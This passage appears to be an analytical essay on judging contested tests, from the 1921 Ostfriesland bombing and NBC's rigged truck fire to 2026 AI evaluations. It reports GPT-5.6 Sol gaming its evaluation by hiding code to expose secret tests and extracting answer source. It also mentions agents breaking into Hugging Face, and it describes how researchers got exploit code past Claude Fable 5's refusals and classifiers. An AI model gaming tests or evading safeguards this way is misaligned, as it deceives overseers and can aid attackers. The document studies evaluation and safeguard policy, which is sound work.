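An exercise three weeks earlier gave some idea of how much it mattered that the Ostfriesland was at anchor. Navy seaplanes had to find the old battleship Iowa at sea and drop dummy bombs on her while she zigzagged slowly by remote control. Mitchell declined to take part. Two of 80 bombs hit, compared with 16 of the first 57 dropped on the Ostfriesland. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the planes flew about twice as high over the Iowa, which was also a smaller ship. Johnson, defending his own crews, estimated that 15 of the 80 would have hit a ship the size of the Ostfriesland.

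Press' *Bombs and Battleships* (1921), a New Zealand newspaper report, shows that the two sides were arguing about different claims. The Army's air chief said the real lesson was that a bomb could sink a battleship. Naval officers replied that everybody knew this already, and that under war conditions the Ostfriesland would have survived practically uninjured. The test had proved the air chief's claim about what a bomb could do, but it could neither confirm nor refute the officers' prediction about what would happen in war.

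On 19 August the advisory Joint Army and Navy Board concluded that the tests "do not prove that the battleship is obsolete", according to JFK+50's *Do Not Prove the Battleship Is Obsolete* (2021). That conclusion was correct, but it left open what the Navy should do.

Scrapping the battleships would have been expensive and hard to reverse, and it made sense only if bombers could hit moving, defended ships far from land. Naval aviation was worth building on almost any reading of the test, because a fleet needed planes to scout, direct its guns and drive off enemy bombers. Johnson didn't expect aircraft to make battleships obsolete immediately, but he warned that any navy without a trained air force would be in serious danger against a navy that had one. He thought aircraft could not operate on the high seas without carriers.

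The Navy set up its Bureau of Aeronautics that summer. It was already converting a coal ship into its first carrier, and a pilot took off from it in October 1922. Under that year's Washington Naval Treaty, the United States scrapped most of the battleships and battle cruisers it was building and turned two of the battle cruisers into carriers. The treaty was mainly about money and diplomacy, so it didn't settle whether Mitchell was right.

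The Army got a second test in September 1923, when it bombed two more old battleships. Mitchell had asked for sturdy ships with steam up and full magazines, but according to Naval Gazing (2020), he got stripped hulks in much the same state as the Ostfriesland. Both sank quickly, but the test didn't settle the dispute because it repeated the contested conditions.

The Second World War provided better evidence. Johnson wrote that, from what he had heard, high-flying Japanese bombers never hit a US warship that was under way, but dive bombers, torpedo planes and suicide pilots sank many. The objection about a moving target was therefore right about high-level bombing, but wrong if taken to mean that aircraft posed no threat to a fleet.

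### A rigged fire and a real fuel tank

A decision can also rest on something else when a test is deceptive. On 17 November 1992 the American television programme Dateline NBC reported that General Motors' full-size pickup trucks of 1973 to 1987 were liable to burn in side crashes because the company had put their fuel tanks outside the frame. It showed a car hitting one of the trucks and a fire breaking out. NBC did not tell viewers that the testers had attached small toy-rocket igniters under the truck.

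General Motors tracked down the wrecked trucks, exposed the igniters and sued NBC on 8 February 1993. NBC's presenters read out an apology the next evening. NBC had concealed the alteration and deserved the embarrassment.

The film was always weak evidence, because a truck with a well-placed tank might also burn if fuel spilled and someone had put an igniter beneath it. The likelihood ratio of the fire was not far above 1. When the deception came out, a viewer whom the film had convinced should have returned to their earlier view. The deception didn't show that the tanks were safe. At most, the use of igniters suggested that the testers doubted the truck would burn without them, which would be mild evidence in General Motors' favour.

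NHTSA, the regulator in the car-seat dispute, had other evidence. Consumer groups had petitioned it about the trucks in August 1992, three months before the broadcast. It opened an inquiry that December and looked at records of fatal crashes and at General Motors' own tests and documents. In April 1993, two months after NBC's apology, NHTSA asked the company to recall the trucks. General Motors refused, saying the trucks met the federal standard for fuel leaks in a crash and were safe overall.

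In October 1994 the Transportation Secretary, Federico Peña, announced an initial finding that the trucks had a safety defect, and linked the fuel tanks to about 150 deaths. General Motors disputed this. In a December settlement, the company agreed to put more than $51 million into safety programmes, and the government closed the inquiry without a recall. Safety campaigners objected that this left millions of trucks on the road with the same tanks.

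The settlement doesn't prove that the trucks were defective, since General Motors didn't admit a defect and the government might have lost in court over a truck that met the standard of its day. But the inquiry had continued for almost two years after the film lost all credibility, because the crash records did not depend on NBC's igniters. Discrediting a test removes only one reason to believe a claim, and any other evidence for it still has to be addressed.

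### Three numbers for GPT-5.6 Sol

The evaluator METR had to make a judgement in June 2026 after its main measurement had failed. It was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reports that Sol cheated repeatedly. It hid code in its submissions to reveal one task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

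METR normally counts cheating as failure. Scored that way, Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding the attempts in which Sol cheated gave about 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is wide because Sol had cheated on several of the long tasks that would have revealed most about its limits.

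The highest figure is more than 23 times the lowest, a far larger gap than between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores. Counting cheating as failure probably understates Sol's ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. But its ability is overstated if cheating counts as success, because finding the answer doesn't show that Sol could do the work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the low figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the high one corresponds to tasks that take nearly seven working weeks.

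METR said that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. METR based this judgment on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI, which suggested that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research.

This is a reasonable way to decide when a test fails, but the evidence has two weaknesses. The other scores came from OpenAI, and a trend is a poor guide to whether a new model departs from it. Evaluators most need to catch sudden jumps in ability. A rerun with tighter instructions and fixes for the known loopholes might give a usable number, because METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats.

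METR also treated the visible misbehaviour as a mildly good sign, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse problems too. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide it. This reasoning has some merit, but it means that either an increase or a decrease in cheating could be good or bad news. An evaluator who argues this way should say in advance which observations would count as alarming.

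OpenAI also had some control over the report. Its communications and legal staff had to review and approve it, and the company could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says it understood the review to cover only confidentiality and changed no conclusions because of it. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### OpenAI classifies Astra

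Two months later OpenAI had to judge the cyber abilities of Astra, a model it was still developing and stood to profit from. It ran the first tests itself. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 August, said that after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

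"Cannot rule out" is a weak claim. It means only that OpenAI was not confident enough that Astra lacked these abilities, not that Astra probably had them. A weak claim can still justify a precaution if the possible loss is large and the burden of the precaution is small enough. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, let compliant work continue, and began monitoring Astra whenever it worked as an agent.

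OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported that the restrictions had caused great cost and delays to the company's research. OpenAI estimated that monitoring increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by roughly 20%. It had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, partly in response to the July incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The costs and delays therefore can't all be attributed to caution about Astra's test results.

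OpenAI used the time to collect better evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, a problem called contamination. To address this objection, it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

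On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. A sceptic could still object that the definition requires "many" systems, while the expert-led work that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, an outside company that tested the model, gives mixed support. Astra solved 39% of the challenges that Irregular rated Hard, up from 17% for Sol, but neither model solved any in the hardest group, Elite.

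The objection matters less than it seems, because the classification did not stop the release. It led OpenAI to add safeguards and to give the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers before other defenders. Security researchers would have waited longer than necessary for a useful tool if OpenAI had classified Astra too high, and criminals might have had the same tool with weaker safeguards if the classification had been too low.

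AISI's Zero Energy test in December added support, although the router mistake had given both Astra models a head start. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to run the next version of the test from both inside and outside the network, which should show how much the mistake helped.

Companies don't need to wait for that result before tightening their security. Engadget reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised them to take old systems offline and to treat any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date. The centre's Peter Haigh said none of this advice was new. The advice would have been sensible even if no model had broken into the simulated network, much as the Navy needed aircraft whether or not a battleship under way could survive bombing.

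### What caution costs

Even someone who applies the rule perfectly will raise many false alarms. If developers pause whenever p is 0.30, L is 100 and D is 20, seven in ten pauses will turn out to be unnecessary. Each pause was still the right decision on the evidence available, but people who keep seeing harmless systems held back may stop believing the warnings.

Safeguards can also cause false alarms. OpenAI warned that its protections for Astra might mistake legitimate work for misuse or unauthorised behaviour, even in long tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explains that if an action is flagged, users of ChatGPT or Codex may have to review it, while a task running through OpenAI's API stops.

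Delay also harms people, though they are harder to identify. If a hospital's engineers can't use the best available model to find a flaw in their network, an attacker may find it first. D therefore has to include the harm the system would have prevented, as well as the developer's lost sales. In cybersecurity, that harm can be a large part of D because the same ability helps both attackers and defenders.

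Pausing a product after every frightening result, without asking how sound the test was, also encourages alarming tests. Anyone who wants a pause, such as a competitor, a campaign group or a company that sells protection, can get one by designing a frightening test. Television producers have a similar incentive, because a truck that catches fire is more interesting to watch than one that doesn't. Developers have mixed incentives, since labelling a model "Critical" warns the public but also advertises how powerful the model is.

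The opposite incentive may be more dangerous. A developer that expects every worrying result to delay it by months has a good reason to test less thoroughly or withhold what it finds. A policy of automatic pauses could therefore leave regulators with fewer warnings, especially while developers run most of the tests.

Institutions can reduce both problems by requiring stronger evidence for more burdensome precautions. A preliminary test can justify a few days of restricted access, but an indefinite ban needs a result that a harmless system would have been unlikely to produce, and preferably a rerun of the test by someone else. It also helps to say at the start what will end the restriction, because a pause without such a condition can easily outlast the doubts that justified it. OpenAI's paused work could resume once it met the new security requirements, and on 28 August the company restarted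 a large training run that it had held back.

The people who decide whether to pause rarely bear both the losses from pausing and the harm from not pausing, and no formula fixes this. A developer bears much of the loss from a pause, while strangers suffer most of the damage from a cyberattack, so the developer will tend to pause too little. People blame a regulator for a disaster but seldom for benefits that never arrive, so it may pause too much and leave customers with the losses. The 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 also carried this risk.

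## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two of Anthropic's AI models three days after their release. Amazon and other companies had told officials about a way around the safeguards on one of them. Both sides accepted that researchers had got something past the safeguards, but they disagreed about how much that showed and whether it justified taking the models away from all their users.

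### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they share one underlying model, which the company considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and had heavy safeguards, including classifiers that block requests or answers that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defending software.

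Amazon called government officials on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. On 12 June officials tried unsuccessfully to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, and users lost Fable 5 at about 10 p.m.

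Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reports that on 26 June the government let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

The legal basis was unusual. The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The department also counted remote use of a model as an export, although it had concluded in three published opinions that remote access to cloud software was not one. The letter relied partly on a rule about technology reaching the military-intelligence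 services of countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied to every foreign person worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and the case was still open when the controls ended.

### What the researchers tested

Amazon's report is unpublished. Most of what outsiders know about the test comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security. Anthropic privately gave her a copy of the report and asked for her opinion. She sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department and once helped renegotiate an international agreement on export controls. She was also campaigning to have the controls lifted, as the title of Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* shows.

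According to Moussouris, the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and the less capable Claude model Opus open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused at first, but the researchers got usable output from it after several manual steps. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass, but Anthropic accepts that its safeguards were set to block this kind of output out of caution.

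Anthropic's description of that output changed slightly. On the night of the order, the company mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris saw this part of the work as testing repairs. Her account and Anthropic's may be compatible, since code that triggers a flaw can help a defender check a repair and help an attacker begin an attack.

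One of the three main objections that critics of the order made to the test was that the flaws it used were already known or had been planted. An attacker gains little from learning about a published flaw, and a planted one isn't in any product people use. The researchers also knew that there was something to find, as AISLE did when it gave models isolated code, so the test doesn't show that Fable 5 would find unknown flaws in a large program. But the planted flaws had the advantage that no model could have memorised them. And if a classifier let through a request it should have blocked, it failed whether or not the flaw was new.

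Critics also pointed out that people had done part of the work. This would be a serious objection if Amazon had claimed that Fable 5 could carry out an attack by itself. It matters less for the claim that someone could get round the safeguards, because attackers can do manual steps too. The need for manual steps mainly affects how many attackers could succeed and how much work the model would save them.

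Most of the argument was about the claim that weaker models could do the same. Anthropic said that Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and a number of other weaker models had found the same flaws as Fable 5. It tested more models on the code that demonstrated an attack, and reported that all eight could produce it:

- Claude Haiku 4.5
- Claude Sonnet 4.6
- Claude Opus 4.6
- Claude Opus 4.7
- Claude Opus 4.8
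- GPT-5.4
- GPT-5.5
- Kimi K2.7

Anthropic made this comparison itself, and it wanted its product back on sale. It didn't say how many attempts each model had, how often each flagged flaws that weren't there, or whether the other models got the same manual help. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether conditions were equal, though the claim is plausible for simple, published flaws.

CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of security specialists made the same point in an open letter, saying that several commercial and open models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi, could reproduce the results. The letter shouldn't count as independent confirmation, though, because Moussouris wrote that her colleagues hadn't yet read the paper. Their general knowledge of what such models could do is useful, but they couldn't check this particular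 test.

If the comparison is right, the output itself gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't have obtained from a model already on sale. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all releases of advanced models, because every safeguard in the industry has some narrow bypass.

### The government's reasons

Officials had a better case than the known flaws suggest. David Sacks, who by then co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, described the source as "a highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government. The Next Web's *Amazon’s CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke directly to the Treasury Secretary. Amazon's warning is more credible because the company had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sold access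 to its models, so it stood to lose from a shutdown.

Several other companies called as well. Their evidence isn't public, and accounts of it differ widely. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five others found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Axios' sources said Amazon had accessed "portions" of them. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential bypass, a narrow one. Moussouris read one report, so her criticism can't cover anything the other callers may have shown officials.

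An administration official also explained to Axios why the order covered only Anthropic. The official said that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the level that Mythos had set. Any model at that level would have to go through the administration, so that the government could first make sure its own defences were strong enough. This is a reasonable answer to the comparison with weaker models. A small safeguard failure is more worrying in Fable 5 than in GPT-5.5, because somebody who fully broke Fable 5's safeguards would get something close to Mythos 5, which is more capable than GPT-5.5.

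The two sides disagree most sharply about what happened on the Friday. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Another source told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". Officials told Fox Business that the company's attitude had destroyed trust. Fox Business' sources also said the government had told Anthropic this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI.

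People close to Anthropic say the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take the models down, with no details of the threat. They say the company never refused to fix anything, and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. They also say Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection.

Officials are right that Anthropic did not withdraw Fable 5 before the order arrived. The claim that it refused to fix the problem is much less certain, and no company could have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes. The practical choice that afternoon was whether to pause. By the expected-loss rule, a pause of a few days could have been sensible even if the bypass was probably minor, because the possible damage was large. But Anthropic had to decide without seeing the government's evidence, and when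 officials made their own decision, they did not know whether weaker models could do the same.

The order was also broader than the problem that prompted it. Amazon had tested the safeguards on Fable 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design, and Anthropic protected it by restricting who could use it. Officials learned nothing new about that arrangement from a bypass on Fable 5, yet the organisations using Mythos 5 for defence, including the National Security Agency, lost access to it under the order. The government restored Mythos 5 first, which is consistent with the view that it had been the less urgent concern.

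Some critics suspected that the administration had a motive other than security. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models, and the two were still in court. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised doubts about whether security was driving the decision. He accepted that some models might need export restrictions but wanted clear rules and consistent standards. Such doubts are a reason to have someone outside the dispute check the evidence.

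In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to. S&P Global (2026) reports that an ordinary licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but an is-informed letter doesn't need their formal approval. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had called. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks.

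When Kessler was asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre elsewhere in the department, and said the government makes its own independent assessments. His answer doesn't establish that CAISI reproduced Amazon's result before the letter went out. Amazon called on Thursday evening and the order came on Friday afternoon, which left less than a day to do so. A review by other departments might have caught the problem with Mythos 5, since a Defense Department agency was among the organisations that lost access.

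### Why harmless output can matter

An inspector who carries a dummy pistol through an airport checkpoint has found a real problem, because the guards would probably have missed a real pistol too. Researchers who test an AI model's safeguards also have good reason to use harmless material, since nobody wants them to build a working attack on a power station just to show that they could. So it isn't enough for a developer to reply that the output was harmless.

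Anthropic's better reply is that it had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that only requests that looked very clearly safe would get through. The company calls this band of blocked but probably harmless requests a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A minor bypass can get a request in the margin past the classifiers without reaching anything dangerous. On this account, the bypass that was found did only that, which is little evidence that dangerous requests could also get through.

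Which comparison is right depends on what the same technique would have done with harder material, which Amazon's test doesn't show. The researchers used only simple flaws, so they would have got the same kind of answers whether the bypass was narrow or gave access to everything Mythos 5 can do. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, meaning the result barely helps distinguish a harmless gap from a disastrous one.

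A more informative test would use flaws that Mythos 5 can find and ordinary models can't. It would compare how well Fable 5 with the bypass, Fable 5 without it and Mythos 5 find them. All three share the same underlying model, so differences in the results would mostly reflect the safeguards. If Fable 5 with the bypass did nearly as well as Mythos 5, officials would have been right to worry. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its account gives results only for the flaws in Amazon's report.

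The code that demonstrated an attack is harder to dismiss than the rest. In July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and shouldn't block. It classes finding flaws that other models can also find as "low-risk dual use", which the classifiers allow in many cases. But it classes developing exploits as "high-risk dual use", which it expects to block, and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. A demonstration for one simple flaw, with people doing some of the steps, may not fit that description. Still, it was closer to a weapon than Anthropic's phrase "routine defensive cybersecurity work" suggests.

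Amazon found the bypass within three days of the release, and that speed also matters. Anthropic had reported that thousands of hours of attempts to break the safeguards before the release had not produced a universal bypass, meaning one that opens a wide range of dangerous behaviour. The two facts are compatible because a narrow bypass is much easier to find. But if companies found narrow ones within days, officials could reasonably expect people to find more, including some who would not report them to the government. Anthropic had other protections for that case, such as keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could detect attacks and shut them down.

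### What ended the dispute

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the rest may yield information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user is notified and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

A block rate of 99% is less reassuring against someone who can keep trying. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

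1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The true figure should be lower, because Anthropic's rate is above 99% and its monitoring is supposed to detect repeated attempts. The rate also applies only to this technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would work against a different one.

Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders, who need help finding flaws, repairing them and checking the repairs. The 99% figure is evidence against her first claim, at least if fixing the behaviour means blocking the reported technique, but the extra false alarms support her second.

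CAISI then tested the safeguards. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new versions and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI's verdict is known mainly through this statement by Anthropic, whose model it was testing. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, describes CAISI's work as evaluating models before release and doing related research, but contains no verdict on Fable 5. Readers therefore can't see what CAISI tried, how often it succeeded, or whether it would have described the safeguards as strongly as Anthropic did.

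Anthropic's statement also covers the old safeguards. If it is accurate, a centre that the Commerce Department relies on for assessments found very strong protection in the version that the department had forced off the market. That would be awkward for the government, although strong safeguards can still have an important gap.

Independent testers can compare safeguards more openly. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organisation FAR.AI reports running the same attacks on four advanced models. It found hundreds of reliable bypasses for the two weakest models and none for the two strongest.

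Anthropic also made commitments to the government. It promised:

- earlier access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release
- prompt notice of significant bypasses, and access to the repairs so that officials can test those as well
- staff and computing for joint research and government testing
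- work on a shared, voluntary standard for the whole industry

CyberScoop describes the outcome as an agreement between the company and the department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a vaguer explanation, writing that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Bove concluded that the release was more or less back where it stood before the government intervened.

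The public evidence shows that the order became unnecessary, but not that it was wrong. Commerce lifted it after the safeguards had changed and Anthropic had promised closer cooperation, so officials can say that it worked. Tests of the new classifier showed that Anthropic had closed the reported gap, but they didn't show how dangerous the gap had been, which was the original dispute.

If Anthropic's comparison holds, Amazon's report was too weak to justify suspending both models for all users for two weeks or more. It could have justified a short restriction on Fable 5 while CAISI reproduced the bypass and tried it on harder flaws. Officials may have had stronger evidence from the other companies, but if so, they have not made it public.

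### Four criteria for rating a bypass

Anthropic blamed some of the confusion on the lack of any agreed way to say how serious a bypass is. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version at the start of July, as Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported. The scale has four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, including weaker AI models.
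- Breadth is how many different attacks the same technique helps with.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little work and skill it takes to turn the technique into an actual attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

Anthropic adds up the scores to get a level from 0 to 4, and intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the level if they think the formula has missed something, but they may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the bypass gets level 0, "Informational".

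The public evidence about Fable 5 points in different directions on every criterion.

| Criterion | Evidence for a low score | Evidence for a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Anthropic says weaker models on public sale produced the same output | Fox Business reports that the bypass opened the full abilities of the more advanced model |
| Breadth | The known output covers finding flaws and one demonstration of an attack | The technique worked on more than one flaw |
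| Ease of weaponisation | The researchers did several steps by hand | Anthropic officials called the bypass relatively simple |
| Discoverability | The report is unpublished | Amazon found the technique within three days |

If Anthropic's facts are right, the bypass gives no capability gain and is level 0, but if the facts in Fox Business' report are right, it could be near the top of the scale. The criteria therefore wouldn't have settled the argument in June, but they would have helped everyone on that Friday afternoon's phone calls see that they were arguing about whether the bypass gave attackers anything new.

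A simple bypass also scores higher on two of the scale's four criteria, because it is easier to find and easier to use. When Anthropic's officials told the government that the bypass was simple, they meant that it was no great achievement. That defence helps Anthropic only if the capability gain really is zero.

Stopping at zero makes sense for output that anyone can get elsewhere. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have been severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour would score zero.

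The scale's weakness is that the score depends on what the finder happened to try. Researchers who test a powerful bypass only on simple flaws will see output that weaker models can match, and the finding will rate as informational on the scale. Anthropic lets assessors raise the level in such cases, but they would first have to suspect that the test was too easy. A safer rule would require a trial on hard material before anyone may score a finding zero.

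*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed a similar scale four days before the controls ended. Its criteria are how many kinds of request the bypass works on, how dangerous the resulting content is, how many people could reproduce it, and whether it still works in long conversations or when the model acts on its own over many steps. The last criterion matters because a real attack takes many steps, but Anthropic's list does not include it separately.

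CNAS also wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to do the scoring, through a permanent process that would reproduce each reported bypass, try variants of it and test it on other companies' models. In June, Anthropic had done the comparison with other models itself, and its critics had to rely on the company's account of the result. Government testers would have had no model to sell, but they would still have worked for the administration that was in dispute with Anthropic.

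### Where the rules stood in December 2026

The industry's scale moved to the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes version 1.0 of the forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework, which closely resembles Anthropic's draft. It scores much the same four criteria from zero to three and again gives capability gain the most weight. The forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.

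The forum made two useful changes. It now says that a score of zero means ordinary security practice should deal with the bypass, not that the bypass is harmless or that a company may ignore it. It also gives the highest score for capability gain if the model can do about as much with the bypass as it could with no safeguards. For Fable 5, this suggests the comparison with Mythos 5 that both Amazon's critics and the government needed.

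The federal rules are harder to describe because the government has not published the most important document, the framework for testing AI models. The executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials met their 1 August deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

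A month later it had still not appeared. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing them with other governments. He called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Kessler's remarks to Congress in July give that description some support. He said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary route.

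Companies had already responded. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI said it would first release its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners after talks with the government. It added that it didn't want such reviews to become the long-term default. A developer that releases a model this way may avoid a sudden order, but its customers wait longer, and outsiders can't judge whether the tests justify the delay.

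On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a one-page accord with the White House. They voluntarily agreed to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). On 4 October President Trump announced a federal task force, which has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

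Officials met the companies again on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. These steps may help companies find problems earlier. The White House did not announce a date for publishing the testing framework, or for deciding how officials should check a reported bypass before they order a model off the market.
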